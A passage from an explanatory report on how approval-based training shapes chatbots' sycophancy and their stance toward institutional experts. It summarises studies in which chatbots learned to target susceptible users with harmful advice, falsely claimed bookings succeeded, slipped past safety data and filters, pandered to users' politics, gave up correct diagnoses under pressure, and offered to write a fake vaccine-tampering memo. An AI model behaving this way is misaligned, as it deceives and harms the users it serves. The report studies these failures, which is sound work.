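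The team then tried other clues, with half the users susceptible. The chatbot learned to target susceptible users even when the only clue was that they preferred red to blue, and it learned this faster than it had from descriptions of gullibility. Without any notes, it could still use what people said in the conversation, though less accurately. It gave harmful replies in about 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% with the others.

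A parent's complaint about the health agency is a much clearer signal than a favourite colour. The Bradley-Terry example earlier in the report showed how a reward model could learn a separate pattern for sceptics from their votes. In this experiment, a chatbot learned such a pattern from a very small group. Two per cent of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week in spring 2025 would be ten million people.

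A model would probably learn the pattern less efficiently from real ratings. The simulated users rated every conversation and never changed their tastes, whereas Meta's users gave a heart to about one reply in a thousand. If 2% of users are sceptics and few of them ask about vaccines, a company might collect only a handful of relevant ratings among millions of others.

### Safeguards that failed

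Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety data into every round of training. This did little to reduce harmful therapy replies, even when safety data made up three quarters of the total. It also made the harmful chatbot look less sycophantic than the original on a common test, which measures how far a chatbot's accuracy on quiz questions shifts when the user hints at an answer. The average shift was 14 points for the original chatbot and 6 points for the harmful one trained with safety data. The chatbot that targeted 2% of users scored 13 points, almost the same as the original.

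The researchers also used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training. Filtering often helped, but no version worked in every test. In the booking test, it stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming success, but the chatbot learned to talk people out of booking instead. For example, when one user asked about a weekend pass to a film festival, it warned that watching subtitles for several films can be tiring. In the therapy and political tests, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful examples, but the chatbot still became harmful by learning from the borderline ones that remained. The reply to the truck driver came from a chatbot trained with a filter.

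A filter that removes contemptuous answers might have the same problem. Even if it removed every answer that called the agency corrupt, ratings could still favour answers that only sounded doubtful about it ("officials have their reasons, but you know your child"), none of which would look bad enough on its own to remove.

### Competing for votes and likes

The chatbots in those tests answered one person at a time. In *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), a model wrote one message for a whole audience, much as a politician or influencer does on social media. The audience was 20 characters played by GPT-4o-mini. The models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for real candidates for the US Congress, and social media posts about news stories. Their instructions were to stay faithful to the source material.

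For each product, candidate or story, the model wrote two messages and the audience chose between them. One training method taught the model to imitate the message the majority chose. The other also taught it to predict what the audience members thought of both messages. El and Zou then tested the trained models on about a thousand new candidates, using GPT-4o to check the statements. The "vote share" below is the trained model's share of simulated votes against the same model before this training, so 50% would be a tie.

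| Model and training | Vote share | Statements with populist language | Statements with added figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, choices only | 52.4% | 26.7% → 30.0% | 5.7% → 7.0% |
| Qwen, choices and comments | 53.0% | 26.7% → 29.9% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Llama, choices only | 54.2% | 23.0% → 24.5% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Llama, choices and comments | 54.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% | 5.1% → 6.4% |

The paper's summary reports that a 4.9% gain in votes came with 12.5% more populist rhetoric and 22.3% more disinformation, but these figures come from different models. Llama gained 4.9 points, while the increases in populist rhetoric and disinformation came from a Qwen model that gained 2.4 points. Those increases are also relative, so 12.5% more populist rhetoric means about three more populist statements in every hundred.

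The study defined "disinformation" narrowly, as any number in a message that wasn't in the source material, and used GPT-4o to check for it. This check would flag a correct unemployment figure if the candidate's biography had left it out, and would miss a false claim that contained no numbers.

Competing for approval often made the models' messages worse, but not always. On social media, Qwen won 57.5% of the likes after training on choices and comments, and the share of its posts with added figures rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Llama's posts also became more popular, but its share with added figures fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. In sales, Llama won 55.9% of choices, and its rate of misleading claims rose from 2.3% to 2.6%.

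### What counted as populist

El and Zou measured populism by having GPT-4o answer yes or no to whether each statement contained heated populist wording. The question gave "the system is broken", "take back" and "fight for the people" as examples. They compared GPT-4o's answers with human judgements on 20 statements. The two agreed on 18, and GPT-4o labelled the other two populist when the human did not.

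El and Zou treat populism as harmful partly because it can erode trust in institutions by portraying experts and public offices as corrupt. But the question to GPT-4o doesn't mention experts. So a candidate who promised to "fight for the people by funding our public health scientists" would count as populist, while one who calmly said that the health agency's scientists take orders from drug companies might not.

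In their main example, a model called a candidate a "powerful defender of our Constitution" before training. After training, it wrote that the candidate would oppose "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution". The second version is more hostile, but it attacks political opponents and presents the candidate as protecting an institution. This is the kind of partisan hostility found in studies of feeds, and it is further from contempt for experts than the anti-elite Facebook posts that Jost and colleagues counted. Scientists and statistical offices are also unlikely to come up in campaign statements.

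It is also hard to tell how much of the rise is real. The paper's margins of error come from having GPT-4o grade the statements three times, so they show how consistent the grader was, not how much the statements might vary by chance. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Llama's rate of populist language before training was 23.0% in the first set of tests and 20.9% in the second. Training can't explain that difference of 2.1 points, which is larger than either of Llama's rises in the table.

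The direction of the change is more convincing than its size. Populist language became more common in all eight comparisons (two models, two training methods and two audiences), and the average relative rise was larger with the second audience, at 19.3%. Added figures in campaign statements didn't become more common on average with that audience. El and Zou suggest that populist language may appeal broadly, whereas the appeal of other tactics depends more on the audience.

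If that is right, the result matters for the fourth link, because a message written for everyone can't match each reader's views. A rise in populist language here is a general shift, of the kind that critics see in feeds. A chatbot answering one person at a time might not shift in the same way, since it can give each user a different answer.

It is also unclear whether the audience's choices caused the rise. El and Zou compared trained models with untrained ones, and training on any campaign statements might make a model write more like a campaigner. Including a model trained on randomly chosen statements would have shown how much of the rise came from the audience's preferences.

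### What simulated users can and can't show

Language models filled nearly every role in these experiments. In the work by Williams and colleagues, one model wrote the opening messages, another played most of the users, and a third judged how harmful the replies were. This let the researchers study encouragement of drug use without endangering anyone, but it also limits what they can conclude about real users.

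Most importantly, the researchers decided what the users liked. They instructed the simulated user in the political test to prefer answers that fitted its ideology, and susceptible users in the therapy test to want support for the habit. They therefore assumed, rather than found, that these users would rate agreement highly. The study tests the third link, whether training acts on such ratings, and finds that it does so quickly and thoroughly. Williams and colleagues clearly acknowledge the assumption, and argue that the results matter as long as a small share of real users give feedback of this kind.

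El and Zou left more to the simulation by describing each character and letting GPT-4o-mini decide what that character would choose, so they didn't write the appeal of populist language into the instructions. But the choices may reflect the model's preferences more than any voter's. Their example characters include Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a bitter actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. El and Zou acknowledge that a simulated audience may favour writing that resembles its own.

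They checked one result with people. Participants compared sales pitches by Llama before and after training and preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, close to the simulated result of 55.9%. However, the 925 choices came from only 38 people judging 49 pairs of pitches, so the margin of error is wider than for 925 independent opinions. The study didn't test the campaign statements this way. People who judge sales pitches much as GPT-4o-mini does may still differ from it on whether to believe a health agency.

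Simulated users also can't learn anything outside the conversation. A real parent might ask a paediatrician, read the agency's website or see a child fall ill, then come back and give the chatbot a thumbs-down. El and Zou note that real users might penalise made-up facts for this reason, which would reduce the harm. But people often rate an answer within seconds, before checking anything.

Finally, neither study was designed to match the real mix of opinions about experts, so neither provides the numbers needed for the calculation in the previous section.

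### Sycophancy that was already there

The best evidence against blaming sycophancy on training for user approval comes from Yang and colleagues, who found that three families of open models were already sycophantic before preference training began. Their three tests measured whether a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects, agrees with the user's opinions on politics, philosophy and AI research, and protects the user's self-image when giving personal advice. The table shows each score before and after preference training.

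| Test | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up a correct answer | 53.4% → 48.0% | 60.5% → 63.8% | 50.9% → 45.1% |
| Agreeing with opinions | 91.8% → 91.8% | 79.6% → 81.8% | 84.8% → 92.0% |
| Protecting self-image | 76.6% → 74.2% | 83.9% → 87.9% | 74.5% → 73.7% |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, lowered it in four and left one unchanged. The four rises averaged 4.2 points. Across all nine comparisons, the score rose by an average of about 0.3 points.

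Some of the habit comes from pre-training. On the opinion test, where 50% would mean no tendency to agree, the models scored 71% to 72% after learning only to predict text. A model can evidently learn from ordinary writing that replies tend to match the views of the person being answered. That alone might lead it to respond sympathetically to a parent who distrusts the health agency. OLMo 3's agreement with opinions rose most, by 11.7 points, in a stage after preference training that involved no user approval, when the model trained on problems whose answers a computer can check.

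Yang and colleagues also measured sycophancy in the training data, using the difference between each model's internal activity when it agreed with a user and when it didn't. By this measure, the preferred answers in the preference data were more sycophantic on average than the rejected ones in all three families. But supervised fine-tuning used between 7 and 43 times as many examples, which were about equally sycophantic, and the four most sycophantic datasets in each family came from that stage. They conclude that developers' choice of example answers may matter more than users' preferences.

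This is a serious problem for the simple story that chatbots become flatterers because users reward flattery. It means that removing thumbs-up ratings wouldn't remove most of the sycophancy. But it doesn't show that approval training is harmless, because developers trained these models on collections of preferred and rejected answers, not on live ratings or session lengths from the models' own users. In the public collections that Meta's researchers examined, voters only slightly preferred agreement, so training on those collections should have only a weak effect.

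Williams and colleagues studied the opposite extreme, in which users always rewarded the same thing and the chatbot learned from them over repeated rounds. Their result is easy to reconcile with that of Yang and colleagues if the effect of training depends on how consistently raters favour agreement and how long the developer trains on their ratings. Commercial chatbots' ratings presumably fall somewhere between. Their users judge answers to their own questions and seem to favour agreement more than paid annotators do, but the ratings are sparse and compete with other rewards.

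Yang and colleagues may also have underestimated the role of preferences. SmolLM3 agreed with users' opinions 91.8% of the time before preference training, which left little room for an increase. Stronger models that had already been through preference training wrote many of the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning, so some sycophancy that seems to come from the examples may have begun as approval of an older chatbot. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this. As a first check, they scored a public collection of human preferences and found it less sycophantic than either kind of training data, but they couldn't examine the older models' own training. The models they tested are also small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

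### Warmth without ratings

Training a chatbot to sound friendlier can also make it less reliable. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) took 3,667 pairs of messages from real conversations and rewrote the chatbot's replies to sound warmer while keeping the content the same. They fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten pairs and compared each model with its original version.

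On average, the warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals. The increase was 8.6 points on medical questions and 5.2 points on a test of whether models promote conspiracy theories. It was 11 points when users stated a false belief along with the question, and 11.9 points when they expressed sadness. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, with one exception, so they hadn't simply become less capable.

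Ibrahim and colleagues also trained two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. These cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Fine-tuning in general therefore doesn't explain the errors, and warmth probably does.

This experiment did not test approval training, since no users rated anything, but it suggests an indirect way that such training could make a chatbot less accurate. Training on hearts made Meta's chatbot more cheerful. If users reward a cheerful tone, a developer who follows their ratings could end up with a chatbot that makes more medical errors and agrees more often with false beliefs, even if no user ever rewarded an error. The warm models did especially badly when users expressed both emotion and a false belief. An example would be a worried parent who already believes that spacing out vaccines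 is safer.

The consequences for experts are less clear. A wrong medical answer contradicts what doctors know, but it contains no claim about whether to trust them. The conspiracy test is more relevant because many conspiracy theories accuse officials or scientists of lying. But that test used only 125 questions, and the study reports how often the models gave bad answers, not whom those answers accused.

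### The missing measurement

These four studies measured harm, agreement, factual errors, added figures and populist phrases. Each of these can rise while the model still recommends that people trust their doctor. None of the studies measured a model's attitude to scientists, health agencies, courts or newsrooms before and after approval training.

Much of the material needed to test this already exists. Yang and colleagues tested models whose developers have published a copy from every stage of training, so anyone could ask each copy the parent's question about vaccines and count the answers that attack the agency's honesty, competence or motives. Researchers could run El and Zou's campaign statements through a grader again, asking about experts instead of populist phrases. Williams and colleagues have published their code, so researchers could add simulated users who trust or distrust an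 agency in realistic proportions.

Attacks on experts are probably rare in any well-behaved chatbot, so researchers would need about 2,300 answers from each copy to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2%. A language model can easily produce that many. Training several copies in the same way would take more computing, but it would show how much of a difference could be due to chance.

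Meta has already trained three models that differ only in how much weight their training gave to hearts from real users. These may be the most useful models to test, because any difference in how they talk about experts would not depend on a guess about what users like.

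## Do today's chatbots defend institutional experts or undercut them?

In a large test from 2026, most chatbots gave the scientific answer on climate change even to users who doubted it. The evidence on vaccines is more mixed, and several models have abandoned correct medical answers when the user kept arguing. Nearly all of these tests measured whether a chatbot repeated experts' conclusions, and few looked at what it said about the experts' honesty, competence or motives.

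### The argument that chatbots restore expert influence

Dan Williams, the philosopher who holds audiences more responsible than algorithms for what spreads on social media, thinks chatbots have the opposite effect from social media feeds. He calls language models "a technocratising force" that will "shift influence back towards expert opinion" (quoted in Roper, 2026, *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*). His essay on the subject, *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*, is dated 3 March 2026 (Language Log, 2026, *AI ↔ Social Media?*).

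The news site Hvylya summarises his three reasons. Developers build chatbots to be accurate and useful, not to hold people's attention. Chatbots are polite, while people who argue on social media are performing for an audience. And a chatbot can take someone through the evidence and address their particular doubts, which no newspaper can. A parent could ask about vaccine ingredients, then about a cousin's bad reaction, and get a patient answer each time.

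The claim about what developers aim for is the weakest of these, since OpenAI reportedly released one version of ChatGPT partly because users came back to it more often. Williams calls his thesis "highly speculative" and says it rests mostly on his own extensive use of chatbots. This is a limitation because someone who asks careful, calm questions may never see the answers that a frightened or angry user gets. He also warns that expert opinion is "often biased and wrong", as Hvylya reports, and that chatbots might reduce the variety of views in society.

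Williams builds on an argument by the journalist Dylan Matthews, whose *Pro-social media* compares chatbots with American network television in the 1960s, when 90% of the televisions in use at dinner time were tuned to one of three similar newscasts. The networks relied heavily on official sources, which gave viewers a shared but slanted picture of events. In 1961 the head of CBS fired a journalist for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging segregation in the South.

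Even if Williams is right, chatbots could spread experts' conclusions without helping the institutions that reached them. In the defending answer from the vaccine example, the chatbot tells the parent to keep to the schedule but never mentions the agency, so a parent who follows this advice may credit the chatbot rather than the agency.

### The *Financial Times* test

Later in March, the *Financial Times* journalist John Burn-Murdoch tested the idea in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*. He used tens of thousands of survey responses about policy and society to compare several widely used chatbots, including GPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. Language Log identifies the source of the responses as the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey.

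All the chatbots nudged people away from the most extreme positions. Grok steered conversations towards the centre-right on average, and GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek towards the centre-left. Hardliners on both sides moved away from extreme beliefs, on average, even when the chatbot knew their politics.

No real person changed their mind in this test. In a critique for UnHerd (2026), James Rosen-Birch explains that language models played the users. Burn-Murdoch gave half of them beliefs taken from the survey and had them all discuss politics with the chatbots. He then calculated where each user would end up:

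new position = 0.8 × user's position + 0.2 × chatbot's position

Burn-Murdoch's result is compatible with chatbots mirroring their users' views a good deal. Suppose a hardliner is at 10 on a scale from 0 to 10, and a chatbot that knows nothing about the user answers at 5. The hardliner moves to 9. If the chatbot learns the user's politics and answers at 9 instead, it has gone four fifths of the way towards the user's view, but under the formula the hardliner still moves away from the extreme, to 9.8.

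Rosen-Birch objects that the 20% weight has no basis, because the study Burn-Murdoch cited for it tested chatbots that researchers had told to persuade people. This is a fair criticism of the size of the nudge, but the direction would be the same with a weight of 5%.

A bigger difficulty is that moderate answers can differ from expert ones. Many policy questions have no expert answer, and where one exists, it may be at one end of the scale. Experts agree that vaccines don't cause autism, for example, so a chatbot that moved everyone to the middle on that question would undercut them.

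The test also can't show whether training on user approval made the chatbots more or less moderate, because Burn-Murdoch compared finished products, not copies of one chatbot trained with and without user ratings. The chatbots may be moderate despite approval training, or partly because of it, since ratings from users with opposing politics could favour answers that offend neither side.

### What happens to people who ask

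Experiments on people give Williams some support, though more on facts than on trust. Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute and their collaborators surveyed 2,499 British adults just after the July 2024 general election. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports that 32% of chatbot users had asked a chatbot about politics or current affairs, equivalent to about 13% of eligible voters.

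The team then had 1,147 people research political topics, using either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) or a search engine. The topics were climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Participants judged true and false statements, including some statistics, such as the number of migrants who arrived in 2023. Both groups came to believe the true statements more and the false ones less, by nearly the same amount.

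This study also measured trust directly, by asking participants before and after their research to rate statements such as "I TRUST experts to report accurate information about climate change", along with matching statements of distrust. Neither chatbots nor search engines changed trust by a detectable amount. But the analysis combined trust in experts with trust in politicians, the mainstream media, the internet and AI systems, so a rise in trust in experts and a fall in trust in politicians could have cancelled out. Participants also spent only about 18 minutes on their research.

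In a further trial with 1,711 people, the researchers told GPT-4o to be as sycophantic as possible and tell users what they wanted to hear. People's beliefs and trust changed no differently than with ordinary GPT-4o, possibly because the participants were researching factual questions and the sycophantic chatbot may have given them much the same facts as the ordinary one. That would fit Rathje and colleagues' finding that one-sided facts do more than validation to make people's attitudes more extreme.

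Conspiracy theories are a harder test, because believers often distrust official sources. In experiments published in 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had people describe a conspiracy theory they believed, then discuss it with a chatbot that argued against it. Belief fell by about 20%. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) repeated the experiment with 2,193 Americans, removing possible causes of the drop one at a time. Participants initially rated their belief at about 80 on average, on a scale from 0 to 100.

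| What the chatbot did | Model | Average fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Argued with evidence | GPT-4 | 10.9 |
| Gave facts without trying to persuade | GPT-4 | 11.6 |
| Argued with evidence, after participants learned that it would try to change their minds | GPT-4 | 9.1 |
| Tried to persuade without evidence or reasoning | GPT-4 | 3.8 |
| Argued with evidence | GPT-5.2 | 14.6 |
| Sent one tailored message | GPT-5.2 | 11.8 |
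| Talked about something unrelated | GPT-5.2 | 1.4 |

When the chatbot told people that the theory was false without giving evidence, it had only about a third of the effect. The chatbot also persuaded people with little trust in AI. These results support Williams's point about answering a person's particular doubts, and suggest that a chatbot can persuade people of an expert conclusion without asking them to trust any expert.

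Most participants did not give up their theory. After they talked to GPT-5.2, their belief still averaged 65.9, and 23.1% of those who had started above the midpoint ended below it. More importantly for the comparison with feeds, the researchers had instructed the chatbot to argue against the theory, so the experiment shows how a chatbot can support expert opinion but leaves open what it does when nobody has told it which side to take.

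Chatbots can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories when instructed to. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and told a chatbot to argue either for or against it. A version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when arguing against. The ordinary version complied just as readily and raised belief by 11.9 points when arguing for it.

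Adding an instruction to use only accurate arguments cut that increase to 4.6 points, while the chatbot remained about as effective at arguing against the theories. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to argue for them. So a developer's instructions and safeguards can strongly affect which side a chatbot helps, regardless of what users would have rewarded.

Participants preferred the chatbot that argued for the conspiracy theory. When it had no safeguards, they rated its arguments 4.11 out of 5, against 3.84 for the chatbot that argued against the theory, and found it more collaborative and informative. Conspiracy theories generally accuse powerful people of secret wrongdoing, so this experiment comes closer than those on personal quarrels to testing whether users reward distrust. Participants were also undecided at the start, so they weren't simply rewarding agreement with a firm belief.

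However, the participants had chosen theories they found partly credible, and Costello and colleagues suggest that the opposing chatbot may have seemed adversarial because it challenged their judgement. The chatbot arguing for the theory could also invent striking evidence. Participants may have rated it as they did because they agreed with it, liked hearing something new or liked accusations, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

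### Sceptics who ask about climate and vaccines

If chatbots tend to mirror users, they should do so when someone who doubts the experts asks a question without any instructions to the chatbot. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six models: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3, Gemma 4, Mistral Small 3.2 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The scripted user revealed a randomly chosen view in small talk, asked a question and then pressed twice for a direct answer.

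On climate change, five of the six models kept to the scientific consensus with every kind of user, and Grok accommodated sceptics the most. On abortion, GPT moved towards each user's view, Gemma refused to take a side, and Grok accommodated only conservatives. Claude took a position with 35% of strongly conservative users and almost nobody else, but did not adopt their view.

All six also agreed with users about whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so they could mirror users' opinions. If approval training had taught them a general habit of siding with users, something else in their training or instructions overrode it on climate change. GPT mirrored users on a question of values that no scientific body could answer.

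Timoneda used the models without the apps that most people use, so the results leave out features such as memory of earlier conversations.

Some models even respond to doubt by stating the consensus more often. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested three small open models on questions about climate change, vaccine safety and evolution. As the climate questions became more sceptical, Llama-3.1-8B asserted the scientific consensus about three times as much, Qwen2.5-7B did so moderately more, and Mistral-7B hardly changed. Expressions of worry had little effect on any of the models. A chatbot that behaved like Llama would state the expert consensus more often to a parent who doubts the health agency than to one who trusts it.

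*AI Pandering* (2026) reports nearly the opposite. Language models posed as users with various politics and talked with ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety, without ever stating their ideology. The chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60–90% of conversations. They also expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts and recommended different news sources depending on the user's politics. The effect was strongest for users with extreme views.

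The two audits disagree less than they seem to. *AI Pandering* counts how often a chatbot moved towards the user, however small the movement. A chatbot that went from "the vaccine is safe" to "the vaccine is safe for most people, though your concerns are understandable" might count as having moved. Immigration is also largely a question of values, where Timoneda would expect more mirroring. But vaccine safety is a scientific question, so the vaccine result still suggests that chatbots that hold firm on climate change may not do so on every scientific subject. The two audits may also have tested different models, because *AI Pandering* appeared in March and Timoneda chose models in July.

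A chatbot can do harm by understating how certain a fact is, even if it never criticises experts. Bhattacharjee and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how vaccines cause autism and is told that the picture is "complex and still debated". That reply leaves out that scientists overwhelmingly reject the link.

The different news recommendations are more directly relevant to institutions. A chatbot that sends conservatives to one newsroom and liberals to another isn't necessarily telling either group to distrust the other group's newsroom. But it would matter a great deal if it sent distrustful users to websites that attack established newsrooms rather than to the newsrooms themselves.

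### When the user keeps arguing

*Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a user disputes a medical fact. The researchers wrote a false claim contradicting the verified answer to each of 500 questions and ran 1.2 million trials on five open models. The models endorsed the false claim 2.5% of the time when it came with the question, and gave in to it 7.0% of the time when the user made it after the model had answered correctly.

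When challenged, GPT-OSS-120B gave in 0.4% of the time and a version of DeepSeek-R1 gave in 14.1% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B's low rate suggests that making a chatbot helpful doesn't have to make it give in.

Users who claimed to be physicians succeeded more often (9.0%) than those who presented themselves as laypeople (5.1%). Citing invented sources lowered the success rate, from 8.7% with no source to 5.7% with several fake guidelines, apparently because the models spent more effort checking the evidence. A parent who insists without citing a source might therefore be more likely to sway these models than one who cites a dubious study.

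Repeated pressure had a far larger effect on some older models. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Beliefs Collapse*, challenged nine models up to three times after a correct diagnosis. GPT-4o had the best initial accuracy but often gave way:

| How the user challenged GPT-4o | Correct diagnoses abandoned by the third challenge |
|---|---|
| Asked it to check again | 16% |
| Suggested that a wrong answer was safer for the patient | 58% |
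| Offered a plausible but wrong argument | 63% |
| Spoke as the hospital's chief of medicine | 96% |

Across the four kinds of pressure, the steadiest of the nine models kept 92% of its correct diagnoses and the least steady kept under 2%. The worst cases come from a test designed to make the models fail, in which the user kept pressing without ever offering valid evidence, so they are weak evidence of how often models abandon correct diagnoses in ordinary use.

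In both studies, the models yielded more readily to someone who claimed medical authority. This is sycophancy, but the models gave up established medical knowledge out of deference to a supposed doctor rather than contempt for experts. The same weakness could still help people who attack institutions, because a user with real or invented credentials who says that the health agency is wrong might move a chatbot further than an ordinary sceptic could.

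### Long conversations

Three challenges take a few minutes, but some people discuss a suspicion with a chatbot for hours. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) tested ChatGPT's chat interface and found clearly more harmful behaviour and less protective behaviour from GPT-4o than from GPT-5. In one conversation about vaccine conspiracies, GPT-4o went along with the user as the conversation moved to cold storage, labels and barcodes. It then offered to write a fictional whistleblower's memo about tampering with vaccine vials, followed by a "fake internal response that tries to deny everything."

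GPT-4o's offer to write the memo comes closest, of all the replies described here, to the distrusting answer, because a memo of that kind portrays the people responsible for vaccines as liars. But the researchers picked the conversation as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such offers are. It also doesn't show that user ratings caused the offer, although GPT-4o's April 2025 update had a reward based on them.

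Matthews is otherwise optimistic but says sycophancy worries him most. He suspects, though he admits he doesn't know, that chatbots endorse delusions only for a minority of users after long conversations, and that the threat of lawsuits is pushing companies to prevent this.

With memory, the problem could depend less on one long session. According to CJR's *Your Chatbot’s Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026), AI companies are putting a lot of effort into tools that remember users' conversations, search histories and social media feeds. A parent who complained about the agency last month might then start the next conversation already recorded as a sceptic. In the tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, even a short description of the user made chatbots more agreeable.

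### Grok's instructions about the media

Some distrust of institutions comes from a developer's instructions. In July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published instructions telling its chatbot Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. This comes close to devaluing expertise, since it discounts journalists' views because they are journalists. But the instruction applied only to "subjective" viewpoints, not to the facts that newsrooms report.

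Someone at xAI wrote this instruction, which didn't require user ratings, and the company could remove it without retraining the model. An auditor who saw only Grok's answers could easily mistake the instruction's effects for behavior learned from users.

The instruction fits xAI's stated aims. Timoneda writes that the company's leaders presented Grok as an alternative to chatbots they considered too "woke", and that by 2025 its answers to a fixed set of questions had shifted to the right. Between Grok 3 and Grok 4.3, the model stopped accommodating liberals on abortion but kept accommodating conservatives. Ratings could have contributed if most of the people who rate Grok are conservative, but the company's stated aims are a simpler explanation, and there is no public evidence on how its ratings divide politically.

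Instructions also have limits. After an immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in her car in Minneapolis, users on X asked Grok whether she had tried to run him over. Matthews reports that Grok said she hadn't, which annoyed many conservatives, and that Claude, GPT and Gemini gave similar answers. He attributes the similarity to the models' very similar pre-training. Because Grok relied on images and eyewitnesses, its answer shows a chatbot contradicting part of its audience, but not deferring to an institution.

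### How far the two answers come apart

Most of the models Timoneda tested would give a sceptic who asks about climate change and presses the point twice about the same answer as anyone else. On medical facts, a single challenge makes a small difference. With users presented as laypeople, the five open models Ping and colleagues tested endorsed a false claim 2.0% of the time when the user included it in the question and 5.1% when the user raised it as a challenge.

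More challenges per conversation could widen the gap considerably. If each challenge had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed in 40% of conversations. The real figure could be lower because success depends heavily on the question. Ping and colleagues found more variation between medical questions than between models, so a chatbot that resists one challenge about vaccines may well resist the next nine. The figure could also be higher if repeated pressure makes later challenges more likely to succeed, as it did with GPT-4o.

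An average can hide a large gap between users who ask once and users who keep arguing. Suppose 1,000 parents ask a chatbot whether to space out vaccines. If 950 of them ask once and 2% get bad advice, that makes 19 bad answers. If the other 50 keep arguing and 40% eventually get bad advice, that makes another 20. The overall rate of 3.9% would look reassuring in an audit, but more than half of the bad answers would go to the 5% of parents who kept arguing. Someone would still have to read those 20 answers to find out whether the chatbot had merely agreed with the parent or had criticized the agency.

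## Where do feeds and chatbots differ, and which way does each difference push?

Most differences between feeds and chatbots make attacking experts less rewarding with users in general, but some make it more rewarding with users who already distrust experts. Training on approval is therefore most likely to produce chatbots that mirror each user's views, telling only sceptics that an agency is corrupt. Training on session length is an exception, because it rewards a chatbot for annoying people when that keeps them talking.

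| Difference | Feed | Chatbot | Chatbot's incentive to undercut experts, compared with a feed's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Chooses among existing posts | Writes a new answer | Could go either way |
| Creators | Compete for attention | None | Weaker |
| Setting | Mostly public | Private | Weaker in general, stronger with sceptics |
| Anger | Replies promote a post | Thumbs-down ratings demote an answer | Weaker if most users trust the agency |
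| Objective | Mainly predicted engagement | Approval and other rewards | Weaker if accuracy is one of the rewards |
| Personal fit | Picks posts for each user | Can word the facts for each user | Stronger with sceptics |
| Session length | Raises a post's or feed's value | Matters to some companies | About the same |

### The same two texts in a chatbot and a feed

Suppose that 70% of users trust a health agency and 30% distrust it. A chatbot can give a defending answer, which supports the agency's advice, or an undercutting one, which says that nobody should believe the agency. These invented figures are the chances that a user approves of each:

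| Answer | Trusting users (70%) | Distrusting users (30%) |
|---|---|---|
| Defending | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Undercutting | 0.3 | 0.7 |

If everyone gets the same answer, the average approval is:

defending = 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.42 + 0.06 = 0.48

undercutting = 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 + 0.21 = 0.42

The defending answer wins because there are more trusting users, even though distrusting users care more about which answer they get. But the chatbot does better still if it gives each group the answer that group prefers:

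mirroring = 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 + 0.21 = 0.63

Now suppose that the same texts are posts in a feed. An approval becomes a like, worth one point. Each text also has a 0.4 chance of drawing an angry reply from any member of the group it offends, and the feed gives a point for that too:

defending = 0.48 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.48 + 0.12 = 0.60

undercutting = 0.42 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.42 + 0.28 = 0.70

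The undercutting post ranks higher because it offends the larger group. Feeds rank posts separately for each user, but they would still show the undercutting post to both groups, including the trusting users it offends. It scores 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 for a trusting user, compared with 0.6 for the defending post, and 0.7 for a distrusting user, compared with 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6.

A 40% chance of an angry reply is far too high for a real feed, but the undercutting post also ranks higher at much lower chances. If likes and replies count equally, it ranks higher once the chance passes 15%. Under Twitter's 2023 weights, which counted a reply much more than a like, it ranks higher once the chance passes about 0.6%, unless enough offended readers press "not interested" instead of replying.

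### Anger that counts against an answer

In a chatbot, the same anger can lower an answer's score. If 40% of offended users press thumbs-down, and each thumbs-down subtracts a point, the answer defending the experts scores 0.48 − 0.12 = 0.36 and the one undercutting them scores 0.42 − 0.28 = 0.14. The defending answer's lead grows from 0.06 to 0.22.

This protects the agency only while most users trust it. If 70% of users distrusted the agency, the answer defending it would get most of the thumbs-down ratings, however accurate it was.

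The protection also depends on the answer reaching users it would offend. A chatbot that mirrors its users' views undercuts experts only when talking to people who like that, so those answers get few thumbs-down ratings.

### Private answers

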